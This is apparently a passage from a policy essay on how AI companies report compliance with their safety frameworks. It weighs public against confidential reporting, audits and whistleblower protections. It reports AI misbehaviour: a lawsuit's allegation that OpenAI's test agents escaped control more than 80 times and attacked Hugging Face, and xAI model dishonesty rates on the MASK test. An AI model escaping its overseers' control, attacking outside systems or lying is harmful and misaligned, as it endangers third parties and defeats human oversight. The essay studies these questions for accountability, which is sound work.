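AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* drew attention to the breach and noted that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged it. The post also argued that the rule was almost useless. MASK mainly tests whether a model will lie when instructed to support a particular conclusion, which reveals little about whether the model has harmful goals of its own.

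This kind of checking depends heavily on close attention. The same post reports that in August 2025, xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute from its Grok 4 model card without announcing the change or updating the card's date.

xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in its December framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. A similar breach could therefore now lead to a penalty. The company says it will regularly review whether it follows the framework, but only that it "may publish" what it finds. The limit is also unclear in one respect. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a later model had a dishonesty rate of 47% with its reasoning mode on and 63% with it off. xAI's framework doesn't specify which figure counts.

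### Meta and the Chinese companies

Outsiders would find it hard to show that Meta had breached its published framework. The version that METR examined in December 2025 covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a critic would have to show that an attacker couldn't carry out the attack with other tools. Gallagher describes alleged failures at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI but none at Meta. That may reflect what outsiders can check more than how Meta behaves.

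Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments, making the same promises as their American competitors. According to METR, none of them had published a framework by December 2025. METR lists DeepSeek and Alibaba neither as signatories nor as companies with frameworks. A rule requiring companies to report on their own frameworks would not apply to any of these five unless it also required them to write one.

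### California sues OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier warning signs.

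The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The introduction to the complaint doesn't identify those policies, so it's unclear whether they include either of OpenAI's published frameworks.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to get a full account.

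OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California's claims remain allegations in a case that is only weeks old.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. But for now, the suit isn't a clear test of whether California will punish a company for breaking its framework.

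### How the cases came to light

| How outsiders found out | Cases | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported it | Anthropic's four shortfalls | Accepts that it fell short, with minimal risk |
| Outsiders compared public documents, releases and deadlines | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards and missing risk tiers | Says it complied |
| | Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro card and Deep Think update | Denies breaking commitments over the card; says it tested Deep Think |
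| | xAI's late framework and Grok Code Fast 1 | Said the model's score was not a serious concern |
| An incident | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Calls it a "warning shot" |

Outsiders can catch a company this way only if it publishes enough information, so a company that publishes less will tend to look better. The case against xAI rests on a figure in its own model card, and the case over GPT-5.3-Codex rests largely on OpenAI's own admissions. The Midas Project brought or publicised most of these cases, so the record partly reflects what one watchdog chose to examine.

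Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these cases. Companies may be keeping nearly all their commitments, or breaking many in ways outsiders can't see. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the commitments that came due, including the many that companies kept unnoticed, and evidence about commitments that outsiders can't observe, such as how well a company protects its weights or monitors its models internally. Several of the known cases also depend on disputed wording, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro case concerns pledges to governments rather than Google's own framework.

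## Is public reporting better than confidential reporting?

Public reporting is probably better for disclosing whether a company kept a promise. The case for publishing the supporting evidence is weaker, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed rules that would require companies to publish a lot about what their models can do, but less about whether they follow their own frameworks.

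### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that large developers publish their frameworks along with "a self-certification that the lab is complying", and that lying about compliance be illegal. The self-certification would have been a minimal compliance report, a public statement with no evidence attached.

A year later, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers certify their compliance to a government agency each year, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. It left open whether the agency would publish the certificates. Incident reports would also go to the agency and be exempt from public records laws. But developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, with enough detail for readers "to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who had seen everything.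 An independent evaluator would publish a review of each report and say whether its redactions were appropriate.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI called for a tougher check on compliance, an annual outside audit of whether a developer has implemented its framework. It didn't specify who could read the audit. The public would have access to frameworks, transparency reports and the results of pre-release tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. Findings from separate assessments, on matters such as AI that speeds up AI research, would go to CAISI.

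In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The reported requests didn't include compliance reports. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies should promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into.

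This was a change of direction for OpenAI. A year earlier, Lehane (2025) had written to Governor Gavin Newsom about counting compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law, and OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Some people also suspect that the new position is self-serving. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune that tougher rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That worry is reasonable for constant monitoring, which is expensive, but a compliance report costs much less, and SB 53's framework duties don't apply to small companies.

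Both companies support publishing frameworks and test results, but Anthropic wants incident reports, and perhaps compliance certificates, to go only to regulators. The two companies may not be typical, since they get the best grades for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index. California dropped its audit requirement to address the concerns of opponents, who included two groups that represent technology companies.

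### The case for publishing

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, so nobody can tell from the framework alone what the company did. For example, Anthropic's 2024 list of its own shortfalls included weak testing methods that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

Public reporting also lets people contradict a company's false claims, if those claims are specific. If a company writes "we finished the biology tests on 27 February", the engineer who ran them knows whether that's true, whereas nobody can disprove "we take testing seriously". Anthropic argued in 2025 that if lying about compliance is illegal, existing whistleblower protections cover the people who expose the lie. A false statement to a regulator can be illegal too, but far fewer people are in a position to notice it.

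Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR's correction depended on both the public claim and access to the private text, which showed that the claim was too definite.

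The remaining argument for public reporting is that a regulator may lack the staff or access to check what a company tells it. If California's complaint is accurate, the state's difficulty getting answers from OpenAI supports this. So does a critique of OpenAI's plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The plan would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, so whether models were tested before release would depend on CAISI's staffing.

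But a regulator's weakness is also a reason to strengthen it. According to the same critique, there are only about five frontier companies, and government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If the regulator were capable, the public would have less need for compliance reports, but without them it couldn't tell whether the regulator was being lenient.

These arguments support publishing each promise, whether the company kept it, and when. They don't require the company to publish its test questions or security details.

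### What could go wrong

Publishing too much could help attackers and rivals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it couldn't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The usual solution is to redact the public version and give an authority the full text.

Redaction can remove much of the evidence from a public report, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

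A compliance report would suffer less from this, because most entries need only a promise, a date and a result. Security is the main exception, because a company that discloses a gap in how it protects its model weights could show thieves where to look. The company should report the gap to the authority immediately and to the public once it has closed it.

Legal risk is a harder problem. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their frameworks, so a company that writes "not met" in a public report comes close to admitting a violation. Companies might therefore look less hard for their own failures. Confidential reporting doesn't fully solve this, because the regulator that receives the admission may also be able to sue.

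A state could instead reduce or waive the penalty if a company found the breach itself, disclosed it quickly and hurt nobody, while keeping the full penalty for hidden or repeated breaches. SB 53 excuses some misleading statements that companies make in good faith, but has no similar exception for breaking the framework. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposed this kind of protection in June 2026. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, but that doesn't rule out a narrow one. State protection also wouldn't stop every private lawsuit, so companies would still have some incentive to avoid looking for breaches.

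Companies could also make their frameworks easier to comply with. Holden Karnofsky has remarked on the pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities. Finding such a capability can trigger expensive safeguards, and compliance reports would add to the pressure because the company could then publicly fail to keep its promises about those safeguards. A company with weak internal checks might give in. A company can also promise less, and OpenAI's statutory framework is already vaguer in places than its voluntary one.

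Minimum standards would help with some of this. Under Anthropic's June proposal, every framework would have to name the models it covers, describe tests and safeguards, identify a responsible officer and explain how the company can change the document. A weak framework could meet all of these requirements. Minimum capability thresholds would be more useful but much harder to set, because there is no agreed way to evaluate even cyber and biological capabilities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. For now, lawmakers could more easily require procedures such as testing before release, retesting at fixed intervals and having a named executive sign the results.

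None of this stops a company from writing "met" next to every promise. That takes an outside check.

### Who checks the company's answers?

Researchers have proposed checks that need very different amounts of access. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) has graders score a framework from A to F on seven criteria. Graders can work from public documents, as with SaferAI's ratings. This method can identify vague promises, but it doesn't show whether a company has kept its promises.

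A compliance review compares what the company did with what it promised. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who does the review, what evidence they see and how much they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that would also examine whether the company's safety and security claims are true, so an auditor could object to a bad test even if the company had run it on time.

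Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they check. In its June proposal, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, and pooled funding could keep evaluators from depending on any one developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and access to internal tools. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

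METR had weaker rights when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could block publication or redact anything, but it redacted nothing. A few weeks later, when METR had greater access, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, probably because the first review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on much more sensitive material. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might not have known how much was missing.

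Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has acknowledged such ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

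OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

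Apollo, which has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

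Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it isn't taking payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI decides which requests for more access to grant, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

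None of these projects reviews compliance with a whole safety framework. The OpenAI assessors will mostly study how the company's models behave and whether its monitoring works. METR's role at Anthropic could come closer, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". But METR's November publications were about the speed and risks of AI research.

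### What employees can reveal

Employees may know months before an auditor arrives that a test was late. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel gives managers a chance to fix the problem, but the company responsible for it still decides whether to make it public.

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its statutory framework, running a test late can count as a violation even if nobody gets hurt.

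However, SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It doesn't cover contractors or people who go to the press, and an engineer in another department who happened to see the test dates might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Anthropic's June proposal would cover contractors and ban contract terms that stop people from reporting to the authorities.

In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race, according to The Next Web. These appeals were about the overall danger, so an outsider couldn't use them to establish that a company had missed a particular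 test. If the company published a compliance report, an employee could say that a specific line was false without revealing much else.

### One late test, reported four ways

The invented company from the earlier example released its model on 1 March and finished its bioweapons tests on 15 March. Suppose its next compliance report is due on 30 June and an outside auditor would publish a statement in December.

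| Design | What the public learns | What the authority learns | If the company hides the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public report | On 30 June: the dates, the reason and the fix | The same, on 30 June | Any employee who knows the dates can see that the report is false |
| Public summary, with the full text to a regulator | On 30 June: the company missed the promise by two weeks | On 30 June: all of this, plus the test details | Employees can challenge the summary, and the regulator can ask for records |
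| Regulator-only report | Probably nothing | On 30 June: the full account | The regulator has to find it, or an employee has to come forward |
| Auditor's statement | In December: a note about the late test, if the auditor considers it important | The same, or more if the law gives it the full audit | The auditor may find it in the company's records |

In all four designs, the public uses the model for two weeks without knowing that the tests are unfinished. A report in June would come too late to help. Only a noncompliance disclosure made on or very soon after 1 March could. This lack of information would matter much more if the tests turned out badly.

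Outsiders would learn the most from the full public report, including some things they don't need. If it contained the biology questions the model answered well, it could help an attacker. With a public summary, readers would still learn about the missed promise, while specialists at the regulator could examine the tests. The company might word the summary too favorably, so it should have to use a fixed format that lists the promise, its due date, the date the company met it and the reason for any delay.

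If a company reported a late safety test only to the regulator, the regulator could order a fix, but customers and rival companies would learn nothing from the mistake. Under SB 53, even the state's annual summary would probably leave it out, because a late test that harms nobody isn't a critical safety incident.

An auditor could catch a delay that the company left out of its own report. But the public would hear about it nine months after the release, and might not hear at all if the auditor wrote only that the company had complied "in all material respects". An audit would therefore work better as a check on the public summary than as a replacement for it.
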